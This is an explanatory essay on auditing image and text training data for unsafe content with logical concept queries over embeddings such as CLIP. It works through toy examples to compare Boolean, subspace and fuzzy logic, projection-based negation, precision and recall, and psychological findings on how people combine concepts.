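# Logical queries over embedding spaces as a way to audit training data for unsafe content

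## What a concept query is and what trusting it requires

A concept query is a search that combines concepts using "and", "or", "not" and a cut-off score. It runs over numerical summaries of the items in a collection instead of the items themselves. Auditors can use concept queries to look for unsafe material, such as pictures of violence or mislabeled examples, in training data, the text and images from which an AI model learns, when there is far too much of it to read. The operators "and" and "not" have exact meanings in logic, but a concept query applies them to numbers that measure only degrees of resemblance. How reliable the results are depends on whether the operators keep their meanings when applied to those numbers.

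### Embeddings and concept scores

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder assigns to a text or an image so that similar items get similar vectors. A dual encoder has one part for text and one for images, and both place their vectors in the same space, so a phrase can be compared directly with a photograph. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowered its similarity to all the other captions in the batch. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only training signal is which image belongs with which text. Training therefore rewards the encoder for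 treating "not" as logical negation only where doing so helps match a caption to its image.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The sum in the numerator is the dot product. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine similarity equals the dot product. A concept score measures how strongly an item matches one concept. It is usually the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and the embedding of a short phrase such as "an injury".

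Suppose an encoder used vectors of only three numbers (common CLIP models use 512 or 768) and gave "injury" the vector (1, 0, 0) and "medical setting" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Three images might then come out as follows.

| Image | Embedding | Injury score | Medical-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man bleeding beside a wrecked car | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Patient with a head wound on a hospital ward | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
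| Empty operating theatre | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The ward photograph's medical score, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The man beside the car scores 0.48 for "medical setting", even though no hospital is visible, because the two concept vectors are close (their cosine is 0.6). Anything that resembles one therefore tends to resemble the other a little.

Real scores between images and texts are lower than these. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presents a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images. It kept English pairs whose image and caption had a CLIP cosine of at least 0.28, and used a slightly lower threshold for other languages. Even these thresholds removed around 90% of the candidates. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which assembles images for training safety filters, uses something close to a concept query in practice. Its pipeline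 compares each image with written descriptions grouped into 55 classes and keeps the image if its best match has a cosine above 0.3. Logically, this is a long chain of "or" with a threshold at the end.

### Why auditors want such queries

A person viewing one image per second without a break would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list the lack of auditing tools among the obstacles to safe models. The tools they describe find repeated passages of text by matching hashes (short fingerprints of a passage). They call for extending these tools to semantic similarity, so that an auditor could find undesirable content by its meaning.

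There are other ways to search a corpus. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text index that lets anyone look up words and phrases in the training data of Apertus, an open language model. Word search is exact and easy to understand, but it finds nothing in a photograph and misses text that describes the harm in other words. A trained classifier handles paraphrase, but only for the categories it was trained on. A large language model can read each item and answer almost any question about it, but this is expensive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with embeddings in which each number stands for a nameable concept. The embeddings revealed larger differences between datasets at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. A concept query over ordinary embeddings is cheaper still, and an auditor can compose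 a new one in a minute.

Dataset creators have often already done much of the computation an auditor needs. Schuhmann and colleagues spent a week on 32 data-centre graphics processors computing embeddings for LAION-5B with a larger CLIP model. They published the embeddings, about 9 terabytes, with an 800-gigabyte search index and a web page for searching by text or image, and invited users to explore the collection and report harmful content. *DataComp* (2023) released its pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs with image and caption embeddings from two CLIP models. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) ships 83.1 million clippings with about 213 gigabytes of embeddings, expressly so that users can search the whole dataset by vector.

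In other cases the embeddings are left over from curation. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) embedded roughly 2 billion web images to pick out those that resembled a few trusted datasets. It used DINOv2, an image-only encoder, so a query over those vectors has to start from an example picture, not a phrase. An auditor who reuses stored embeddings always inherits someone else's choice of encoder. The newspaper project picked small, general-purpose encoders. It warns that specialised uses will probably do better with others, and finding gore is a specialised use.

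Once the vectors exist, a query takes one dot product per item and concept. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ranked 500,000 stored CLIP embeddings in about 3 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. If that rate held, the arithmetic for all of LAION-5B would take roughly 35 seconds, although reading terabytes from disk would take much longer. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026) observe in *NSFL* that people who run such searches typically have a frozen encoder and a finished index. They need to know what they can get out of that encoder, and it is of limited use to them that a differently trained one might respect logic.

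### One query, three ways to run it

Suppose an auditor is checking a corpus of captioned images for violence and gore before someone trains an image generator on it. She has no objection to photographs of wounds from surgical textbooks and first-aid pages, so she runs the query "injury AND NOT medical setting" on the images.

The simplest method is whole-sentence scoring. She types "an injury, not in a medical setting", the text encoder turns the entire sentence into one vector, and the computer ranks the images by their similarity to that vector. Nobody needs to know logic, and the method works with any existing search index. But it relies entirely on the encoder to interpret "not", and Alshehri and colleagues found that with CLIP the word has almost no effect on the ranking.

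She could instead subtract one concept vector from the other. In the toy example, subtracting "medical setting" from "injury" gives (1, 0, 0) - (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.4, -0.8, 0). The cosines of the three images with this vector are 0.36 for the man beside the car, -0.18 for the patient on the ward and -0.72 for the empty theatre, which is the order she wants. A milder variant removes only the part of the injury vector that lies along the medical one. Either way, the query is still a single vector, so an ordinary index can handle it. But because the vector didn't come from encoding a phrase or picture, it may point to a region where the encoder puts nothing.

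With separate scoring, the encoder never receives the operators. Alshehri and colleagues set out the steps for a query of the form "A AND NOT B":

1. Split the query into its concepts, and mark A as required and B as excluded.
2. Score every image on each concept separately.
3. Turn each score into a number p between 0 and 1 that stands for the evidence that the concept is present, and replace p by 1 - p for the excluded concept.
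4. Combine the numbers with a rule that suits "and", such as taking the smaller one.

Their own method adds a last step, which blends the result with the whole-sentence score to keep information about scene and style that the concepts leave out. A cruder version puts a threshold on each score and applies the operators to the yes-or-no answers. With a threshold of 0.5 for both concepts in the toy example, the man beside the car counts as injured (0.80) and not in a medical setting (0.48), so the query flags his image but not the other two. The margin is thin, though. If the auditor had chosen 0.45, his photograph would have counted as medical and the query would not have shown it to her.

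Separate scoring takes more computing because a standard index looks up the neighbours of one vector at a time. The auditor must either scan the whole collection or fetch a long list of candidates for "injury" and filter it, which misses anything left off the list. Alshehri and colleagues found that a full scan took only about 4% more computing than whole-sentence scoring, provided the computer handles all the concepts in one pass.

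### Counting what a query gets right

Suppose the auditor knows the true content of 1,000 images. She runs her query with one of these methods and sorts the images by score.

| Score on the query | Injury outside a medical setting | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | 6 | 14 |
| From 0.20 to just under 0.30 | 3 | 176 |
| Under 0.20 | 1 | 800 |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

Prevalence is the share of the corpus that is what she is looking for, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If she sets the threshold at 0.30, the query flags 20 images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are true finds, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Recall is the share of all the images she is looking for that the query flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raises recall to 90% but cuts precision to under 5%, since she must now review 199 images to find 9.

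AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen matching item scores above a randomly chosen non-matching one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. The table contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs. Each of the 6 matches in the top row scores above the 976 non-matches in the lower rows and shares its row with 14 others. The table does not show the order within a row, so those 14 pairs count half, which gives 983 per match. Counted the same way, each of the 3 matches in the middle row gets 888, and the one in the bottom row gets 400. The sum is 8,962, and the AUC is 91%. A ranking with an AUC this high can therefore still produce a list of flagged images in which more than two thirds are false alarms.

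In real data, even prevalence is hard to measure, because it depends on the judge. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four automatic safety judges assessed the same 1.5 million web photographs, from a dataset that its makers had already filtered, and the share they flagged ranged from 0.94% to 3.38%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports low precision for a text classifier (not a concept query) that graded documents by severity of harm. A second check of 975 documents that the classifier had graded as severe confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-ownership records, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

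### The case for trusting an audit, as five premises

How much trust an auditor needs depends on what she wants to claim. If she only wants to show that a corpus contains some gore, she can look at the top results, and one real find settles the matter however the query produced it. Audits of web corpora have made good use of this. It is another thing to say how much gore there is, or that little remains after someone has deleted the flagged images. Such a claim covers images that nobody has looked at, and it rests on an argument like this one:

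1. Each concept score tracks the presence of its concept.
2. The operators behave like logic.
3. A threshold separates matches from non-matches.
4. A formula over concepts can express the harm.
5. The errors that remain are tolerable at the scale of the corpus, and the auditor can measure them.

Therefore the flagged items are a reliable guide to what harm the corpus contains, and how much.

The "injury" score tracks its concept if it is higher for images that show an injury than for images that don't. Every score in the query has to track its concept in this way, including the scores for excluded concepts, and has to do so on the corpus being audited, with its drawings, film stills and blurred thumbnails. A poor "medical setting" score makes this audit include surgical photographs and leave out street violence.

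A system must also follow the logic of a query, which good concept scores do not guarantee. For the query "injury but not hospital", an image that shows an injury and no hospital should outrank one that shows both. More evidence of a hospital should never raise an image's rank, and rewording the query into a logically equivalent one should not change the results. Vexler and colleagues point out that failures are serious because they give no warning, since a system that treats "A but not B" as "A and B" still returns a confident-looking list.

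The premise about thresholds is needed because an audit has to produce a set of items, and the auditor needs a threshold to turn a ranking into a set. She must be able to choose it without already knowing which items match. If she uses the same threshold for many concepts, as *SafeAtlas-VL* does with 0.3, she also assumes that a given score means the same thing for each concept. Calibration adjusts the scores so that a given value corresponds to the same probability of a match for every concept.

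Suppose all of this holds, and the query returns exactly the images that show an injury outside a medical setting, but the auditor was looking for violence and gore. Her results will include a grazed knee and a war photographer's reportage, and they will leave out torture in a prison infirmary. The error is in the formula, so a better encoder would only match images to the wrong formula more accurately. Anwar and colleagues stress that harm in data often lies in the context. If so, it may be impossible to write a formula for some harms.

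Errors will remain in any case, and their number grows with the size of the dataset. At the rates in the table above, with the threshold at 0.30, an audit of 5.85 billion images would miss about 23 million matches and raise about 82 million false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. An image generator may still be usable if some gore remains in its training data, but no number of child abuse images is acceptable. The auditor must also be able to estimate the error rates. She can easily estimate precision by inspecting a sample of the flagged images, but misses are harder to estimate because they are scattered among billions of images that the query did not flag.

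The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Even flawless concept scores from the encoder don't help if the auditor's formula describes the wrong thing. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure of all five.

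## Three logics for vectors and scores: Boolean, subspace and fuzzy

Before running any query, an auditor can check whether "and", "or" and "not" could keep their logical meaning by comparing them with Boolean logic, the logic of yes-or-no statements. Boolean logic treats a concept as a set of items. "And" keeps the items that two sets share, "or" merges the sets, and "not" takes everything outside a set. An encoder produces vectors and scores instead of sets, so the operators need new definitions. Subspace logic defines them for vectors and fuzzy logic for scores. Both differ from Boolean logic on items that match a concept only partly, which nearly all items do in real embeddings.

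### The laws an audit relies on

Auditors depend on five Boolean laws, mostly without thinking about them.

- Double negation: NOT (NOT A) = A. If an image is not non-medical, it is medical.
- De Morgan's laws: NOT (A OR B) = (NOT A) AND (NOT B), and NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B). Excluding "hospital or film set" in one step leaves the same images as excluding hospitals and also excluding film sets.
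- Distributivity: A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C). Two reviewers can split "injury AND (child OR animal)" between them and pool what they find.
- Non-contradiction: A AND NOT A is empty. No image is both medical and non-medical.
- Excluded middle: A OR NOT A is everything. Every image is one or the other.

The last three laws together let an auditor split a count into parts that sum to the total. Excluded middle makes "injury" equivalent to "injury AND (medical OR NOT medical)". Distributivity turns this into "(injury AND medical) OR (injury AND NOT medical)", and non-contradiction ensures that the two parts do not overlap. If 400 images show an injury, the medical and non-medical counts must add up to 400.

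### Concepts as lines and planes

Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed subspace logic in 1936 to describe measurements in quantum physics, so most of the literature calls it quantum logic. It needs no physics, though. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Hermann Grassmann had discussed its operations in the 1860s, and they suggest that "vector logic" might be a better name. A Boolean concept can be any collection of points. In subspace logic a concept must be a subspace, which in three dimensions means a line or a plane through the origin (or the origin alone, or the whole space). A concept with a single embedding becomes the line along that vector. The operators work as follows:

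- A AND B is the intersection, the vectors that lie in both subspaces.
- A OR B is the span, every vector that one can build by adding multiples of vectors from A and B.
- NOT A is the perpendicular space, every vector at right angles to all of A.

Distributivity fails in the simplest possible case. Suppose an encoder uses vectors of two numbers, with "weapon" at (1, 0) and "toy" at (0, 1). A photograph of a toy pistol has the embedding (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Call the diagonal line through that point P. The weapon line and the toy line span the whole plane, but P meets each of them only at the origin. So

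P AND (weapon OR toy) = P AND the whole plane = P

(P AND weapon) OR (P AND toy) = the origin OR the origin = the origin

Kartsaklis (2014), in *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics*, lists this failure among the important differences from classical logic. In an audit, the picture of the toy pistol would match "weapon OR toy" without matching either term alone. If two reviewers split the query, one searching for weapons and the other for toys, neither would find the picture.

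The auditor's count also misses items. In this plane the toy line is at right angles to the weapon line, so it also represents "NOT weapon". The toy pistol is then in neither the weapon pile nor the non-weapon pile, even though "weapon OR NOT weapon" covers the entire plane. The law of excluded middle therefore holds for the concepts but not for the items. Lehmann (2002), in *Connectives in Quantum and other Cumulative Logics*, argues that the perpendicular space is not a proper negation. Classically, "not A" is true of an item exactly when A is false of it, and an item between two concepts violates that condition.

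A defender can reply that a search doesn't require exact membership. Widdows and colleagues define the similarity between a vector and a subspace as the length of the vector's projection, or shadow, on that subspace. The toy pistol then has a similarity of 0.71 to both "weapon" and "NOT weapon", which seems a fair description. But the auditor still has to choose a threshold. At 0.6 the picture counts as both "weapon" and "NOT weapon", and at 0.8 it counts as neither. The squares of the similarities work better because, by Pythagoras's theorem, they always add up to 1 (here 0.5 and 0.5), and physicists treat such squares as probabilities in quantum mechanics.

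Even with graded scores, the subspace "or" matches too much. In the example from the previous section, "injury" is (1, 0, 0) and "medical setting" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their span contains the vector (-0.45, 0.89, 0), whose cosine is -0.45 with "injury" and 0.45 with "medical setting". An image with this embedding resembles neither concept much, yet its similarity to "injury OR medical setting" is 1. The problem gets worse as more concepts are added. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses a long "or" over 55 classes, with a threshold of 0.3. If the span of 55 concept vectors in a 512-dimensional space replaced that "or", an embedding pointing in a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.33 to the span (the square root of 55/512) and would usually pass, although its highest cosine with any single concept would be only about 0.1.

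"And" has the opposite defect because it matches too little. Two different lines through the origin meet only at the origin, so "injury AND medical setting" matches nothing when each concept is a single vector. Even an example about a patient with a head wound on a hospital ward would not match.

Kartsaklis mentions that subspace logic also lacks material implication, the ordinary "if A then B" that Boolean logic writes as (NOT A) OR B. An auditor might want to verify the rule "if an image shows a weapon, it is a toy pistol". In the plane above, "NOT weapon" is the vertical axis and "toy pistol" is the diagonal. Together they span the whole plane, so a real gun at (1, 0) satisfies the rule. Widdows and colleagues describe a substitute from the information scientist Keith van Rijsbergen, (NOT A) OR (A AND B), which is equivalent to the original formula in Boolean logic. In the plane, the substitute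 reduces to the vertical axis, so the real gun correctly fails. But the toy pistol, which should pass fully, scores only 0.71.

### Removing one concept from another

Search applications have mostly used only this logic's "not". *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied it to search queries. "NOT medical setting" makes a poor query on its own. Lewis (2020) observes that a word is represented by a vector but its negation by a whole subspace. If the embeddings have 512 dimensions, that subspace has 511, so almost any image is close to it. "Injury NOT medical setting", however, yields a single vector, the projection of "injury" onto the subspace perpendicular to "medical setting".

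The formula follows from one requirement. Write a for the wanted vector and b for the unwanted one, and subtract some multiple of b from a so that the result is at right angles to b:

(a - λb)·b = 0, so a·b = λ|b|², so λ = (a·b)/|b|²

a NOT b = a - (a·b)b/|b|²

Here |b| is the length of b. With the vectors for "injury" and "medical setting", a·b is 0.6 and |b|² is 1, so the new query is (1, 0, 0) - 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, -0.48, 0). Rescaled to length 1, it is (0.8, -0.6, 0). The table gives each image's cosine with this query and, for comparison, with the plain difference a - b. The images are the three from the previous section and a new one, a close-up of a surgical wound with embedding (0.99, 0.14, 0).

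| Image | Injury score | Medical-setting score | a NOT b | a - b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a surgical wound | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Man bleeding beside a wrecked car | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Patient with a head wound on a ward | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.28 | -0.18 |
| Empty operating theatre | 0.00 | 0.64 | -0.48 | -0.72 |

Projection ranks the surgical close-up first, although the auditor wanted to exclude medical pictures and the close-up is clearly more medical than the picture of the man beside the car. Plain subtraction gets the order right. Projection makes the query perpendicular to b, so their dot product is zero, and adding medical content to an image doesn't change the image's dot product with the query. (Rescaling the image's vector to length 1 afterwards shrinks the score, but any other added content would shrink it in the same way.) Subtraction gives the query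 a negative dot product with b, here (a - b)·b = 0.6 - 1 = -0.4, so medical content lowers an image's score.

Written in terms of the concept scores of an image d, with all vectors of length 1, the projected query computes

(a NOT b)·d = a·d - (a·b)(b·d)

This is the injury score minus the medical score times the cosine between the two concepts. That weight is just large enough to cancel the injury points an image gets for looking medical. If the concepts are unrelated, the weight is zero and the "not" does nothing. With an encoder that placed "injury" and "cartoon" at right angles, "injury NOT cartoon" would return the same images as "injury", including the cartoons. Boolean "not" doesn't depend on whether the concepts are related.

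Projection does work well for words with several meanings, the problem searchers first used it for. Widdows and colleagues give the example of "suit", whose vector is roughly the sum of a lawsuit vector and a garment vector. If those two are at right angles, projecting away "lawsuit" leaves exactly the garment vector. They report that in the 2003 experiments, vector negation removed documents containing the unwanted word and also documents that used related terms. Synonyms and neighbours of the negated word appeared up to 76% less often than with standard Boolean methods. Those Boolean methods matched words, so they could keep a document about litigation if it never used the word "lawsuit". The result is good evidence for matching by meaning but weaker evidence for projection as a form of "not", because a separate score for the concept "lawsuit" would also catch synonyms. The experiments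 also measured how much unwanted vocabulary remained, and a method can reduce that while losing documents the searcher wanted.

Basile, Caputo and Semeraro, in *Orthogonal negation for document re-ranking*, measured the effect on the ranking. They took the first 1,000 documents that a standard search engine returned for each query and built the vector of an ideal document from some relevant and some irrelevant examples. They then reordered the list by blending each document's original score with its similarity to that ideal. They evaluated the new order by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents come early.

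| Examples used | Plain subtraction | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| None (original ranking) | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Relevant only | 0.421 | 0.437 |
| Relevant, plus irrelevant ones guessed from the bottom of the list | 0.418 | 0.438 |
| 40 relevant, plus 40 that human judges had marked irrelevant | 0.593 | 0.665 |

The large gain requires 40 known irrelevant documents per query, which Basile and colleagues call highly improbable in practice. Those documents came from the same list that the method reordered, so part of the gain probably comes from moving documents already known to be irrelevant down the list. When the irrelevant documents were guessed instead, projection improved almost not at all and subtraction did slightly worse.

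Excluding several concepts from a query is more complicated than excluding one. *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (2022) notes that the result of successive projections depends on their order, unlike "and" and "or" in quantum logic. If an auditor removes "hospital" from a query and then "film set", the result is perpendicular to "film set", but the second step may have put some "hospital" back. Basile and colleagues used De Morgan's law, which holds in subspace logic, to merge all the exclusions into a single negated "or". As a shortcut, they represented that "or" by the sum of the unwanted vectors, which makes the query perpendicular to the sum but not necessarily to each vector. For example, if the unwanted vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), and a query along (1, -1) is perpendicular to that sum but still points partly towards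 the first unwanted concept.

A more recent test compared dropping a concept with penalising it. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025), in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*, used an encoder whose vectors have one number for each word in a vocabulary, so anyone can read what a query contains. For books about monarchs but not European ones, projection gave the word "european" a weight of 0. Their own method, which subtracts only the words in the unwanted query that the wanted one lacks, gave it -1.17. On a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant items among the first ten results, their method scored 0.258 over all queries of this kind, while projection scored 0.235, barely above the 0.233 for ignoring the negation. Plain subtraction scored only 0.120 because it also removed words such as "book" that both halves of the query needed. Projection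 did clearly better than ignoring the negation when the two halves overlapped most, as the formula predicts, because the weight on the unwanted concept is largest there.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic works on scores rather than vectors. Lotfi Zadeh introduced it in 1965 for concepts without sharp edges, such as "tall", which apply to a degree between 0 and 1. If A has degree p and B has degree q, Zadeh took "A AND B" to be the smaller of the two, "A OR B" the larger, and "NOT A" to be 1 - p. Later authors added the product rule, which multiplies the degrees for AND, and a rule named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which adds them for OR and caps the sum at 1. All three approaches use 1 - p for NOT.

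| Rule | A AND B | A OR B | A AND B if p = q = 0.5 | A OR B if p = q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and max | min(p, q) | max(p, q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | pq | p + q - pq | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p + q - 1) | min(1, p + q) | 0 | 1 |

If every degree is 0 or 1, all three rules give the Boolean answers. They also handle the surgical close-up better than projection does. If we use the cosines in the toy example as degrees, the min rule scores the close-up at min(0.99, 1 - 0.71) = 0.29 for "injury AND NOT medical setting", and the man beside the car at min(0.80, 1 - 0.48) = 0.52. Under all three rules, more evidence of a hospital can't raise an image's score for this query if its injury score stays the same.

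Each of the three fuzzy rules breaks a Boolean law at intermediate scores. If an image is "medical" to degree 0.5, it is also "NOT medical" to degree 0.5, so the last two columns of the table also give the values of "medical AND NOT medical" and "medical OR NOT medical". Boolean logic requires these to be 0 and 1. Min and max give 0.5 for both, and product gives 0.25 and 0.75. Only the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 and 1, but it violates distributivity. With three concepts at 0.5, A AND (B OR C) is 0.5 AND 1, which is 0.5, while (A AND B) OR (A AND C) is 0 OR 0, which is 0. An item halfway between concepts therefore drops out of the results when the auditor splits the query, as the toy pistol did. Product also violates distributivity, but the two values are closer, at 0.38 and 0.44.

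Product and Łukasiewicz also break the law that A AND A = A, which is not on the auditor's list. If A scores 0.5, the product rule gives A AND A a score of 0.25. This matters because auditors often combine near-synonyms. An image that scores 0.7 for "injury" and 0.7 for "wound" scores only 0.49 for "injury AND wound" under the product rule, though the second word adds almost no information.

| Law | Boolean | Subspace | Min and max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
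|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negation | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| De Morgan | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Distributivity | kept | broken | kept | broken | broken |
| Non-contradiction | kept | kept | broken | broken | kept |
| Excluded middle | kept | kept for concepts, broken for items | broken | broken | kept |
| A AND A = A | kept | kept | kept | broken | broken |

No fuzzy formula for "and" can keep every law in the table. If an item has degree 0.5 for A, its degree for NOT A is also 0.5, so any rule that computes "and" from the two numbers alone must give "A AND NOT A" the same value as "A AND A". That value would have to be 0 to satisfy non-contradiction and 0.5 to satisfy the repetition law.

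An auditor can recover Boolean logic by applying a threshold to each concept score and then combining the yes-or-no answers. Every law in the table then holds at any threshold. Combining the scores before applying the threshold gives the same result for "and" and "or", because a min reaches the threshold exactly when both scores do, and a max when at least one does. The result can differ for "not". An image that is medical to degree 0.5 also scores 0.5 for "NOT medical", so it passes for both at a threshold of 0.3 and for neither at 0.7. Applying the threshold first avoids this problem but loses the distinction between an image that barely qualifies and one that plainly does, which is why ranking software, including the method of Alshehri and colleagues, combines degrees instead.

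### Why two probabilities are not enough

A degree of truth is different from a probability, so a score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% chance that the concept is present. A grazed knee seen in perfect light may be an injury to degree 0.5, and "an injury and not an injury" is then a tolerable description of it. A blurred photograph may have a 50% chance of showing a stab wound, but there is no chance that it both shows one and doesn't. A cosine mixes degree of truth, probability and association. The medical score of the man beside the car comes from association alone.

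Calibration can turn the scores for each concept into probabilities, but it doesn't give the auditor the probability of "A and B". Suppose 1,000 images all have a calibrated probability of 0.5 for "injury" and 0.5 for "medical setting", so that 500 of them show an injury and 500 show a medical setting. If these are the same 500 images, the probability of both is 0.5. If no image shows both, it is 0. If the concepts are independent, it is about 0.25. The two calibrated probabilities are the same in all three cases, so any formula that uses only them gives the same answer for all three.

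What the numbers do provide is a range. Both things can't happen more often than the rarer one does. And since the probability of "A or B" is p + q minus the probability of both, and cannot exceed 1, the probability of both is at least p + q - 1. Hence

max(0, p + q - 1) ≤ probability of "A and B" ≤ min(p, q)

The Łukasiewicz and min rules give the ends of this range, and the product gives the value for independent concepts. Choosing among the three therefore means assuming something about how the concepts occur together in the corpus. Krasakis and colleagues included a baseline that multiplies scores for "and" on explicitly probabilistic grounds, which assumes independence. But injuries and hospitals are not independent, and neither are most pairs of concepts an auditor would think of combining.

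For rare concepts, the range is narrow in absolute terms but very wide in relative terms. If 2% of a corpus shows injuries and 3% shows medical settings, the share that shows both is between 0 and 2%. If the two were independent, it would be 0.06%. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, that is about 3.5 million images, while the upper limit is 117 million. The number of images that show injuries outside medical settings, which the auditor wants, could also be anywhere from 0 to 117 million. To narrow the range, someone has to look at a sample of images and record whether each one shows injuries and whether it shows a medical setting.

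### Whether an audit can use a looser logic

Several authors deny that Boolean logic should be the standard. Widdows and colleagues imagine someone who says that Oxford is "70 or 80 miles" from Birmingham and that there are buses at nine or eleven. Everyone would accept that the distance could be 74 miles, but nobody would expect a bus at ten. The first "or" includes the values between its parts, as the span of two vectors does, while the second is Boolean. They also recall that search engines moved to graded similarity because, in large collections, simply marking documents as relevant left people with too many to read, while a ranking put the best first.

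"Not" isn't Boolean in everyday speech either. In *Composing Conversational Negation*, Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues (2021) argue that interpreting it takes a broader understanding of what the speaker is negating. Someone in a pet shop who wants "not a dog" probably wants another animal, even though a shelf is also not a dog. Two negations may not cancel out either, as the title of *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) suggests. On this view, a search tool that kept every law in the table would misinterpret its users' queries.

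In *A Quantum Logic of Down Below*, Bruza, Widdows and Woods add that people reason with little time and information, and that rough methods usually serve them well enough. Someone who wants to know how many legs an ocelot has can look at the one in the local zoo and generalise. This is good practice, even though one animal is a poor statistical sample. (They do not think subspace logic in its original form describes such reasoning, because they find its subspaces "too crisp".) But the same argument makes the standard for good reasoning depend on who is reasoning and for what purpose. Institutions have more time, information and computing power than individuals, they write, and typically set themselves stricter goals.

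An auditor looking for one example of gore is like the visitor to the zoo: if a logical law fails, she only has to scroll a little more. An audit that reports how much gore a corpus contains, or certifies that the gore is gone, is an institutional act in Bruza and colleagues' sense. Its readers will add up categories, compare this year's count with last year's and assume that an image outside every category is harmless. These uses rely on distributivity and excluded middle. If a toy pistol drops out of the results when two reviewers divide the work, the audit has missed it, however well the geometry captures its in-between character.

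The choice of logic also depends on whether the question is yes-or-no or a matter of degree. Whether a photograph shows a real child, or whether a document gives working instructions for a nerve agent, is a yes-or-no question, and an answer in between only means that the auditor doesn't know yet. How gory a picture is, however, is a matter of degree, and forcing the answer into yes or no hides a judgement that readers of the audit might want to dispute. *Near-Term Advances in Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022) recommends vector negation as a way to move between areas of meaning instead of removing unwanted items one by one, but an auditor who has to delete or clear individual images needs to work item by item.

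## Conjunction: whether a match for "A and B" needs both

An item's score for "A and B" should depend on the weaker of its scores for A and for B, as in the min rule of fuzzy logic. Psychologists found in the 1980s that people do not judge combined concepts this way. When an encoder such as CLIP scores items against the whole sentence "A and B", its scores do not follow the rule either.

### The guppy problem

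A guppy, a small aquarium fish, is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog and of a fish compared with a trout, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this example in 1981 to argue that fuzzy logic cannot explain how people combine concepts. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.7 and a fish to degree 0.3, the min rule makes it a pet fish to degree 0.3, although it should score higher than 0.7. The product rule gives an even lower score, 0.21, and no average of the two degrees can exceed 0.7.

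That argument rested on intuition, so Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested it on three groups of 20 people. All three groups rated the same 48 pictured objects on a ten-point scale. One group rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective such as "brown", another a noun such as "apple", and the third the combination.

| Type of combination | Adjective | Noun | Combination | Smaller of the two | Average of the two |
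|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective says little about the noun ("sliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 | 7.25 | 7.98 |
| Adjective fits the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 | 7.81 | 8.16 |
| Adjective counts against the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

The rating for the combination is higher than both the minimum and the average in every row. Brown apples follow the same pattern as the guppy. They are bad apples and middling examples of brown, but very good brown apples.

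Separating typicality from membership resolves part of the puzzle. In *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic*, the psychologist James Hampton notes that a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, yet everybody agrees that both are birds. Likewise, a guppy in a living-room tank is fully a pet and fully a fish, so the min rule correctly makes it fully a pet fish.

In the best-known reply to Osherson and Smith, *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995), Kamp and Partee argue that most of the problems come from fuzzy logic and disappear if supervaluation theory replaces it. Supervaluation takes every reasonable way of drawing a sharp line around a vague concept and scores a statement by how many of them make it true. "This is an apple and not an apple" then correctly scores 0, because it is false wherever one draws the line. Kamp and Partee concede that one central problem remains.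 The guppy would still be a problem because any way of drawing the lines that makes something both a pet and a fish also makes it a fish, so "pet fish" can never score higher than "fish".

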